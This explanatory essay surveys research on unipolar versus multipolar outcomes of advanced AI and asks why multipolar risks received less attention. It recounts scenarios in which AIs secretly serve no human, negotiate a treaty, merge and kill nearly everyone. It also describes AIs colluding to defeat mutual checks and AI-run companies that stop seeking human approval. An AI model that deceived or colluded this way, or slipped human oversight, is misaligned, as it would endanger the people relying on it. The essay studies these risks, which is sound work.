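The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has a clear frontrunner, a fictional American company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of other companies and races both its American competitors and a Chinese company called DeepCent. The second-placed project is important in both of the scenario's endings.

The NESS (2026), a sceptics' blog, recounts the "race" ending, in which OpenBrain considers going back to an older model but carries on because of competition from China and other companies. The American and Chinese AIs later arrange a treaty, and the two countries combine their AIs into one. The humans think this has brought peace, but neither AI has been serving them, and in 2030 the combined AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In this scenario, a singleton emerges from a bargain between two projects rather than from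 one project's victory.

In the "slowdown" ending, the US government concentrates computing power in OpenBrain, and outside researchers help the company build an AI whose reasoning people can follow. By then China also has a superintelligent AI, but it is less capable and does not share its developers' goals. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) describes the resulting deal, in which the United States offers China resources in space in return for cooperation.

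A leader might make such an offer even if it would probably win a fight. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the winner takes everything that is left, and fighting destroys a fifth of the total. Fighting is then worth 72 per cent of the original total to the leader and 8 per cent to the follower. A peaceful deal that gives the follower between 8 and 28 per cent leaves both better off. Making the deal last would be difficult, as it is with any promise of restraint from a leader. The humans on each side would also need some way to check that a treaty negotiated by AIs served their interests.

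*AI 2027* is a story, so it can't show that events will go this way, but it aims for accurate prediction, and it predicts that the second project will stay relevant despite the frontrunner. A later variant, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), drops the assumption that OpenBrain dominates the American race. It gives the company two strong American rivals, each only one month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead in early 2026.

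### One developer, many agents and many owners

A project that eliminated every rival would still face problems that involve several parties. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, and David Krueger classify AI systems by how many people and how many AIs are involved. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* explains that they use "single/single" for one person with one AI and "single/multi" for one person with several AIs. A dominant project could easily fall outside the single/single case. If it runs a million copies of its model on different tasks, those copies have to divide up work and settle conflicts. If it sells access, it may also serve customers who want incompatible things.

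The copies may also fail together. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that agents built alike can all make the same mistake, which a human supervisor may read as agreement. If three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors, all three will miss only 0.1 per cent when their mistakes are independent, but still 10 per cent when they are identical copies with the same blind spots. A project that uses its own AI to check its own AI needs to know which figure is closer to the truth.

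Even a single AI with no copies may answer to several people. In the slowdown ending, the successful AI answers to a committee of company leaders and government officials. Its developers have to decide what it should do when the committee is divided, and whether one member can give it secret orders. Research on combining many people's wishes addresses such questions, which would matter more in a unipolar world because nobody outside the committee could correct a bad answer.

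### Is it enough to align one AI with one user?

Some reasons to focus on a single AI don't depend on how likely a unipolar outcome is. Most obviously, nobody can rely on an AI that pursues goals its user never chose, so aligning one system with one user would be useful whether one project dominates or many share power.

The earlier calculation can take this into account. Suppose work on aligning a single AI is fully useful in both kinds of world, while work on relations between parties is useful only in multipolar ones. The relative value of an extra researcher on multipolar problems is then (0.2/2) / (1/98), or about 10 instead of 12. If that researcher's work is useful only if someone solves single-AI alignment, and the chance of that is 50%, the figure falls to about 5. Alignment still deserves most of the effort in these examples, but its usefulness in both kinds of world does little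 to justify an allocation of 98 to 2.

The case for concentrating on alignment would be stronger if solving it also led to solutions to the problems of multipolar worlds. People with reliable AI assistants could ask them to draft treaties, negotiate compromises and design better institutions. On this view, researchers should work on making the assistants reliable and leave the other problems to the assistants.

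Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), argued that safety for many parties does not follow from safety for one. Alignment usually means getting an AI to do what a particular person or institution wants, but the combined effects of millions of such AIs could still be bad for humanity, just as cars that go exactly where their drivers want can still cause traffic jams. If a million independent uses of AI each had the same small chance of causing a catastrophe, each would need to be 99.99994 per cent safe for there to be even a 55 per cent chance of avoiding one.

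Critch scored research areas out of 10 for how much they help to prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. Teaching an AI a user's preferences got 1, because companies will pay for that anyway. Research on combining many people's preferences got 7, and research on holding the makers of AI to account got 8. These scores are personal judgements, and work involving several parties didn't always score higher. Research on understanding what happens inside a single AI also got 8, while training several AIs to interact got only 2, because companies might use the results to deploy fleets of machines that cooperate well with one another and leave people out. Critch (2024) went further in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, arguing that no technical field, including alignment, is sure to help regardless of how people apply it.

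Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) illustrates the danger with a story about a "production web". Companies adopt AI that can manage staff and negotiate deals, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. Countries that relax their rules grow rich, so others do the same. People enjoy very cheap goods and find it hard to prove that anyone has harmed them. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

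AI replaces managers before engineers in one version of the story and engineers first in another, but both versions end the same way. Critch compares this kind of process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops, the others carry on and the straggler hurries to catch up. Shutting down or improving one company's AI would leave the competitive pressure on all the others. Critch therefore wants researchers to look for ways to reduce that pressure as well as improve each AI.

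The story is weaker evidence than it first appears, because its companies were never well aligned. Their real objectives came from training, are opaque, and roughly amount to maximising production. An AI that served its shareholders would presumably notice that they were running out of water, warn the board and propose an agreement with other companies. A defender of Critch's argument could reply that each board might already have told its AI to stop asking for approval, because asking slowed the company down and competitors' AIs had stopped asking. Every board might regret this but be afraid to change course alone.

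The disagreement is partly about whether AI will increase the pressure to compete faster than it improves people's ability to reach agreements. Aligning one AI with one user doesn't settle this, although it would give people a better tool for working on it. Someone who thinks aligned assistants will solve the problem still has to explain how assistants that work for different people would come to trust one another.

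### If a multipolar world later becomes a singleton

A multipolar world might also not last. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis doesn't specify when a singleton would form, so several powers could share the world for decades before one of them won or they all merged. If the final singleton lasted for millions of years, its goals would matter far more than anything about the period before it. So even someone who doubts that the first project will take over has a good reason to care about a singleton's goals.

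The possibility that a multipolar period will end in a singleton is a poor reason to ignore that period, because events during it would determine which singleton emerged. A war might give control to whichever side was most willing to take risks. A negotiated merger might protect weaker parties, or it might produce something like the combined AI in the race ending. Suppose multipolar outcomes have a 20 per cent chance and half of them later collapse into a singleton. Cutting the weight of multipolar research to 10 per cent would be a mistake if the research could influence how that collapse happened.

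### Multipolar dangers as an argument for a singleton

People sometimes use the dangers of a multipolar world to argue that someone should try to create a singleton. The race model seems to support this argument, since fewer teams usually mean less risk. Critch's stories about war seem to support it too. In one, two countries set up AI systems to detect attacks and promise to answer any attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. Having people approve the response doesn't help, because they trust the false alarm and have orders to retaliate.

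The slowest of these dangers is that competition could erode human values. If agents that put all their resources into growth keep outcompeting those that also devote some to art, leisure or their children, the latter may disappear, even if almost everyone would regret it. A singleton could stop this by limiting competition. One participant in Grace's reading group thought it might need only the power to prevent harmful evolutionary change, and could otherwise leave people alone. Christiano disagreed with the picture of the future behind this idea and thought such a limited singleton would not be very important.

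Each of these arguments depends on beliefs about how multipolar worlds work. To conclude that a singleton would be better, someone has to estimate how often races end in disaster, whether deterrence between AI powers would hold, how quickly competition wears away what people value, and how much treaties, laws or better institutions could help. Suppose a singleton has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a good future and a multipolar world has a 50 per cent chance. Seeking a singleton then looks sensible, but if researchers found safeguards that raised the second figure to 70 per cent, seeking one would be a mistake, and possibly an irreversible one. Someone who neglects multipolar worlds because they intend to prevent them may never find this out.

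Researchers have proposed alternatives to a singleton. In a 2007 talk at Stanford (transcribed by another participant in Grace's group), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro favoured a large community of people and AIs living under a constitution. Humans would be too slow to police the AIs, so the AIs would police one another. The plan works only if most of the AIs want to uphold the constitution and something stops them from rewriting it together at the humans' expense. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Since the two countries don't trust each other, much of the plan concerns how each would verify the other's compliance.

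Trying to create a singleton has its own dangers. In the race model, a leader with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 can maintain a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader announces that it intends to rule the world, its rivals may come to see its success as no better than a disaster. Enmity would then rise to 1, lowering the leader's safety level to 0.4 and tripling the chance of disaster to 60 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues recommend lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. A merger would reduce the number of teams without any team having to defeat the others, but its members would still have to agree on who controlled the AI and what it was for.

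## How much attention multipolar outcomes received, and why

Some people who want more research on multipolar outcomes say the topic was neglected because the first people to worry about very capable AI expected one project to pull far ahead. On this account, that first group studied how to make a single AI safe and gave little thought to what several AIs might do. A shortage of research isn't enough to prove this claim about why they chose their work.

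The most direct evidence that researchers neglected multipolar outcomes because they thought them unlikely would be their own written statements saying so. Research agendas that assume a single AI are weaker evidence, since people may study one AI first because it is simpler. If only a small share of papers, staff or funding went to work on multipolar outcomes, that would show neglect but not its cause. It would also help to know whether researchers who expected a multipolar world chose different problems from those who expected a single winner.

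### Signs that researchers planned for a frontrunner

Yudkowsky came close to giving likelihood as his reason in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He wrote that he tended to assume machine intelligence could make very large jumps because he considered this the cautious assumption, thought it discouraged people from building AI they did not understand, and believed such jumps were probable. Only the last reason concerns likelihood. Someone who gave such jumps a 10 per cent chance could still plan for them out of caution, just as engineers build dams to withstand floods they don't expect.

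By 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, hoped that a careful developer would build a limited AI and use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. This plan relied on something close to a decisive strategic advantage, because the developer would have to be far enough ahead to act before its rivals and powerful enough to stop them. But MIRI may have favoured the plan because it had no better one, not because it was confident that such a developer would exist.

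Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, compared five of the field's early research agendas, written between 2014 and 2018. In the earliest, MIRI's Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent help its programmers correct their mistakes. Four of the five agendas, including both of MIRI's, did not directly address AI that serves several people. The fifth, a 2015 agenda by Stuart Russell and colleagues, came close in a section on law and ethics.

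The early plans therefore mostly pictured one AI with one user or a united group of users. But the other two agendas with this gap came from outside MIRI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, covers accidents in machine learning, such as a system causing damage while it explores. It says that people can discuss such accidents usefully without invoking extreme scenarios. So researchers could evidently leave out problems between several parties without relying on any belief about a frontrunner.

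The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on decentralised AI, made the charge of neglect more explicitly in 2025, when it called multipolar scenarios underexplored. It argued that unipolar scenarios are popular partly because people think they are more likely and partly because people think they are safer. This was an impression rather than a count of papers or people, and the institute was inviting grant applications in the area. The point about safety also weakens the charge, because someone who prefers a unipolar outcome for its apparent safety may neglect the alternatives even while thinking them quite likely.

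### Work on multipolar outcomes before 2020

*Superintelligence* has a chapter on multipolar scenarios, in which Bostrom imagines machine workers that are cheaper and more skilled than people at almost every job. He compares the displaced people to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s. Some people might stay in work because customers pay extra for handmade goods. Owners of capital might become very rich, since they would receive the income that now goes to wages.

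Bostrom then argues that if anyone can copy a digital worker in minutes, the number of such workers may grow until their wages barely cover the cost of running them. He asks whether these workers would enjoy their lives, and whether competition might favour minds that are not conscious. He also describes how a singleton might still form later, for example through a second technological leap, a treaty, or large groups of copies that act together.

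One of the 15 chapters in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about multipolar scenarios, while the chapters on controlling an AI and choosing its values mostly concern a single system. Chapter counts are a crude measure, but this one suggests that Bostrom considered multipolar outcomes worth working through even though he thought a singleton more likely than not in the long run. He had also co-written a 2013 model of a race between AI teams.

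Hanson wrote an entire book about a multipolar world, *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that engineers learn to copy human brains into computers before anyone builds human-level AI by other means, and he works out the consequences using standard economics and other social science. Most of the copies, which he calls "ems", descend from fewer than a thousand people. Their wages fall close to subsistence, and the economy doubles every month or so. AI has since advanced by a different route, so many of Hanson's details about human-like minds may never apply, but his analysis of how cheap copying affects wages may still be useful.

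Hanson also worked with Grace's project AI Impacts on a multipolar AI workshop, held on 26 January 2015. Grace (2015) wrote in *Event* that the goal was to find promising, concrete research projects. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* contains 31 suggestions.

Nine of the projects concerned how a multipolar world might come about. One was to study the software industry to learn how far ahead the leading team usually is and how often the lead changes. Epoch AI's index now provides this kind of data for AI. Another was to collect records of how "lumpy" progress in AI had been, since large jumps would make it easier for one project to get far ahead.

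Thirteen projects are about what a multipolar world would be like. Participants wondered whether people could keep their investments while faster minds lived through the equivalent of millions of years. They also asked what would happen to democracy if someone could cheaply create new voters, and whether two parties could build an AI that enforced a deal between them and did nothing else. The other nine are about safety questions, such as whether methods for containing one AI would still work when there were many, and whether inspectors could borrow techniques from nuclear and biological security.

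The organisers marked some projects as concrete, meaning they were more likely to have specific questions and a feasible method. They marked seven of the nine projects on how a multipolar world might arise and three of the nine on safety. Of the 13 on what such a world would be like, they marked only one and parts of another. Even people at a workshop on this subject found it hard to turn its central questions into well-defined research.

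Two weeks later, *Multipolar research questions* (Grace 2015) offered the list to people applying for new grants from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. That programme later funded David Parkes's work on economic mechanisms for AI and Michael Wellman's on AI threats to the financial system. Open Philanthropy, another funder, supported a three-year project for Hanson to analyse a multipolar scenario and predict its likely results. Money was therefore available for at least some of this work, but these few grants don't show what share of total funding it received.

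MIRI also contributed. According to the announcement *Superintelligence reading group*, Grace ran the reading group on Bostrom's book for MIRI. The group spent a week on the multipolar chapter. In 2014 Yudkowsky, Christiano and four colleagues published a paper on cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both do it. They found that a program that cooperates whenever it can prove its opponent will cooperate does cooperate with others like itself, and no opponent can exploit it.

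Such a result would be useful in a world with several powerful AIs. But MIRI was also interested in the general theory of rational choice, so the paper is only weak evidence that its researchers expected that world. It does show that they studied interactions between AIs while many of them worried about a single AI taking over.

### What researchers expected to happen

Grace wrote in October 2014 that few people believed a single AI project would get to dictate the future, often because they doubted that any project could become more capable than the rest of the world in less than a month. Grace didn't specify which people. If the claim covered most people working on AI risk, the field cannot have neglected multipolar outcomes mainly because it expected a single project to dictate the future. If the claim was about AI researchers or the public in general, the small group choosing the field's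 problems may still have expected that.

Better figures come from a survey that three researchers sent in August 2020 to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. The researchers asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and to divide the probability among possible causes. One was the scenario from *Superintelligence*, in which a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, many AIs learn to seek influence and later turn against people. The rest were AIs pursuing goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and any other cause.

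The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five named scenarios, and 20 per cent for other causes. Respondents disagreed widely. A quarter gave the single-AI scenario 5 per cent or less, a quarter gave it 20 per cent or more, and at least one gave it 70 per cent or more. Respondents also reported low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

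Because the question assumed a catastrophe, these numbers aren't estimates of how likely a multipolar outcome is. A respondent might think a unipolar outcome very likely but also expect it to go well. The survey is still useful for judging how researchers divided their attention. The people who ran it thought the single-AI scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although the median estimates were similar. If the stakes and the chances of progress were also similar, researchers who divided their effort in proportion to probability would have given all five scenarios about the same amount of work.

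The survey also found that 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single-AI scenario since entering the field. The scenario's extra share of attention in 2020 did not match opinion at the time, but it may have been left over from earlier opinion. Researchers build up skills, methods and unfinished projects, and can't change subjects every time their estimates change. Some respondents may also have lowered their estimate only because they had heard of new scenarios, rather than because they had come to doubt that one AI could take over.

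Role-playing games are further evidence of what informed people find plausible. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams played the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, all trying to develop AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Often more than one team succeeded on the final turn, a pattern the facilitators call "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Occasionally one side gained a decisive strategic advantage through cyberattacks before anyone had built such AI.

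An ending with several winners could still be unsafe, because each team that deployed the most advanced AI rolled dice to determine whether that AI was safe, and a single failure usually spoiled the outcome for everyone. If three teams each have an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is about 51 per cent. Trailing teams sometimes attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. The facilitators came to believe that the best outcomes often required agreements to protect each state's independence, and they described such agreements as understudied in AI strategy.

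However, the rules make joint wins more likely. Each turn represents two years, so teams that would have finished three or six months apart can finish on the same turn, and the game can't test whether a lead of a few months is decisive. Players could also steal one another's secrets and build on published breakthroughs, as followers can in reality, but the designers had to decide how easy to make this. The games are better evidence that knowledgeable people readily imagine a multipolar ending than that it will happen.

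### How the subject grew after 2020

Critch and Krueger tried to correct the imbalance they had found. Of their 29 proposed research directions, 17 involve more than one person or more than one AI. They argued that a situation with one powerful AI under one person's control would not last long. Outsiders would want to share control, and the creators might disagree about how to use the system. The creators would also have reasons to sell copies, and other developers would try to reproduce the system. Critch and Krueger called this the "multiplicity thesis" and concluded that researchers should prepare technical solutions before they need them.

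Later the same year, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed a field that would use AI research to help people and machines find ways to benefit one another. They compared alignment to a vertical relationship, in which a person has authority over a machine, while cooperative AI would concentrate on horizontal relationships between parties whose wishes all count. They thought alignment research gave too little priority to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment.

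Dafoe and colleagues also found that mainstream machine-learning research had focused disproportionately on games where one player's gain is always the other's loss. There are 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the four possible results, and the vast majority give the players at least some interest in common. Yet when machine-learning papers cited work on interacting agents, about 10 to 15 per cent of those citations went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers. These figures are rough because the papers were sorted by keyword.

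Their proposal soon attracted funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation began in 2021 with a $15 million philanthropic commitment. Interest among readers of AI safety forums was less steady. Most of the figures in the table come from LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a list of forum posts on the subject. Grace's post on decisive strategic advantage is included for comparison.

| Post | Date | Points from voters | Comments |
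|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's reading group on decisive strategic advantage | October 2014 | 24 | 60 |
| Grace's reading group on multipolar scenarios | January 2015 | 9 | 38 |
| Jesse Clifton on problems when several parties deploy AI | April 2020 | 21 | 11 |
| Critch on multipolar failure | March 2021 | 282 | 65 |
| Akbir Khan on why multi-agent safety is important | June 2022 | 10 | 2 |

The multipolar week drew fewer votes and comments than the earlier session, but it came ten weeks later in a long course, by which time some readers had probably dropped out. Points from different years aren't comparable, because the site grew and later gave more weight to votes from established members. Critch's post was still far more popular than the other recent ones. Its "production web" story gave readers a vivid example of how multiple AIs might together cause a disaster, which may have attracted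 more interest than a general appeal for research. Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group* was among those that discussed the post.

Some later work directly addressed how many powerful AIs to expect. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper posted to the Alignment Forum, treats the number of superintelligences as a question to model. It suggests that several would probably be safer for humanity than one, because people would be less likely to lose all their power. The Foresight Institute thought the opposite view had made unipolar scenarios popular.

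By 2025 many more researchers were working on the subject. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, has 44 authors, including researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many universities. Two of the 44, Parkes and Wellman, had received Future of Life Institute grants a decade before. The report distinguishes three ways groups of AIs can fail. Agents with the same goal may get in each other's way, agents with different goals may fight, and agents that ought to compete may collude.

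Collusion between AIs could be a problem even for a single dominant project, because many safety plans use one AI to check another. Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make failures more likely, such as private information, competition that rewards bad behaviour, and agents that keep reacting to one another's changes. Their paper described these risks as "systematically underappreciated and understudied", five years after Critch and Krueger had found much the same.

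Jan Kulveit, one of the 44, also led *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), written with Krueger and others. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions could slowly stop responding to human wishes, even if no AI tries to seize power. This danger doesn't depend on any project being far ahead, and a treaty between leading developers would not necessarily prevent it.

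Researchers continued to study multipolar outcomes in 2026, with models of states racing to develop AI and the AI Futures Project's scenario in which several superhuman AIs compete for control. By 2025, the Foresight Institute's grant programme offered $3 million to $5 million a year, though this also covered areas such as brain research and computer security. More than a handful of people therefore now work on multipolar outcomes. It is harder to say whether their share of AI safety work has grown, since work on single systems has also expanded enormously.

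### Other explanations for the neglect

The researchers who documented the gap mostly attributed it to the difficulty of the single-agent case. Critch and Krueger thought people had concentrated on one person with one AI because this was conceptually simpler, and because getting an AI to do what even one person wants was already hard. Hammond and colleagues likewise pointed out that problems with single agents were far from solved. Neither group attributed the gap to a belief that one project would win.

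Dafoe and colleagues suggested a similar reason for machine learning researchers' interest in games of pure conflict. In a two-player game of this kind, a computer can efficiently find a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. When players have some interests in common, they may need to trust each other or choose between several stable arrangements, and success is harder to define. The researchers' interest in games of pure conflict can't have come from a belief in a frontrunner, since most people who worked on chess or poker programs were not trying to predict the results of advanced AI.

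Until recently, researchers also had few groups of capable AI agents to study. Hammond and colleagues note that such groups are still fairly rare, and that those in use are often tightly controlled, as in automated warehouses. In 2015, a researcher could use a small program to test a proposal for aligning one learning system, but could not realistically find out how thousands of AI negotiators would behave.

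The field was also tiny. A member of Grace's reading group recalled Bostrom saying that only about half a dozen scientists were working full time on how to control very capable AI. Even if 20 per cent of them had studied multipolar outcomes, that would have been little more than one person. Hanson and Grace both spent time on questions about several parties in those years, and the race model was developed to study one such question. Multipolar outcomes may therefore have had a reasonable share of a very small total. The imbalance may have grown later, when AI companies began hiring people to make their own models follow instructions, because companies have a commercial reason to pay for that work and much less reason to pay for research on treaties.

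Few of these early researchers were economists or political scientists. In 2007, Omohundro proposed a society of people and AIs under a shared constitution, and said the idea needed input from economists, psychologists and sociologists as well as engineers. Computer scientists and philosophers are likely to begin with questions that suit their training, such as how to write down a goal or prove something about a program. Researchers in other fields studied bargaining, arms control and institutions, but usually without superintelligence in mind, so a count of AI safety papers would miss their work.

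People could also expect a multipolar world and still see no urgent need to prepare for it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and money spent now could do good elsewhere. Critch and Krueger described another optimistic view, that existing institutions would coordinate the use of powerful AI without new technical tools. Their example was the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger.

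The timing of later work fits more than one explanation. Critch and Krueger, and Dafoe and colleagues, wrote before AI agents were in wide use, around the time most respondents to the 2020 survey had lowered their estimates for a takeover by one AI. Falling confidence in a single winner may have encouraged this work, but Dafoe and colleagues gave other reasons for acting then, including progress in machine learning and the risk that society would settle on bad conventions as AI spread. The larger effort of 2025 came as companies were starting to deploy agents that interact, which Hammond and colleagues gave as the reason it was urgent.

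Expectations clearly changed what people studied in at least one case, when the AI Futures Project dropped the dominant company from its scenario after seeing how close the real race was. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter also gives the likelihood of sudden jumps as one reason for concentrating on them. Otherwise, the link between confidence in a frontrunner and neglect of multipolar outcomes is mostly inferred from what people believed and what they worked on.

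Christiano's career is a good reason to be cautious about that inference. He expected power to be widely shared, but his best-known research, published with colleagues in 2017, was on training a single AI system from human feedback.
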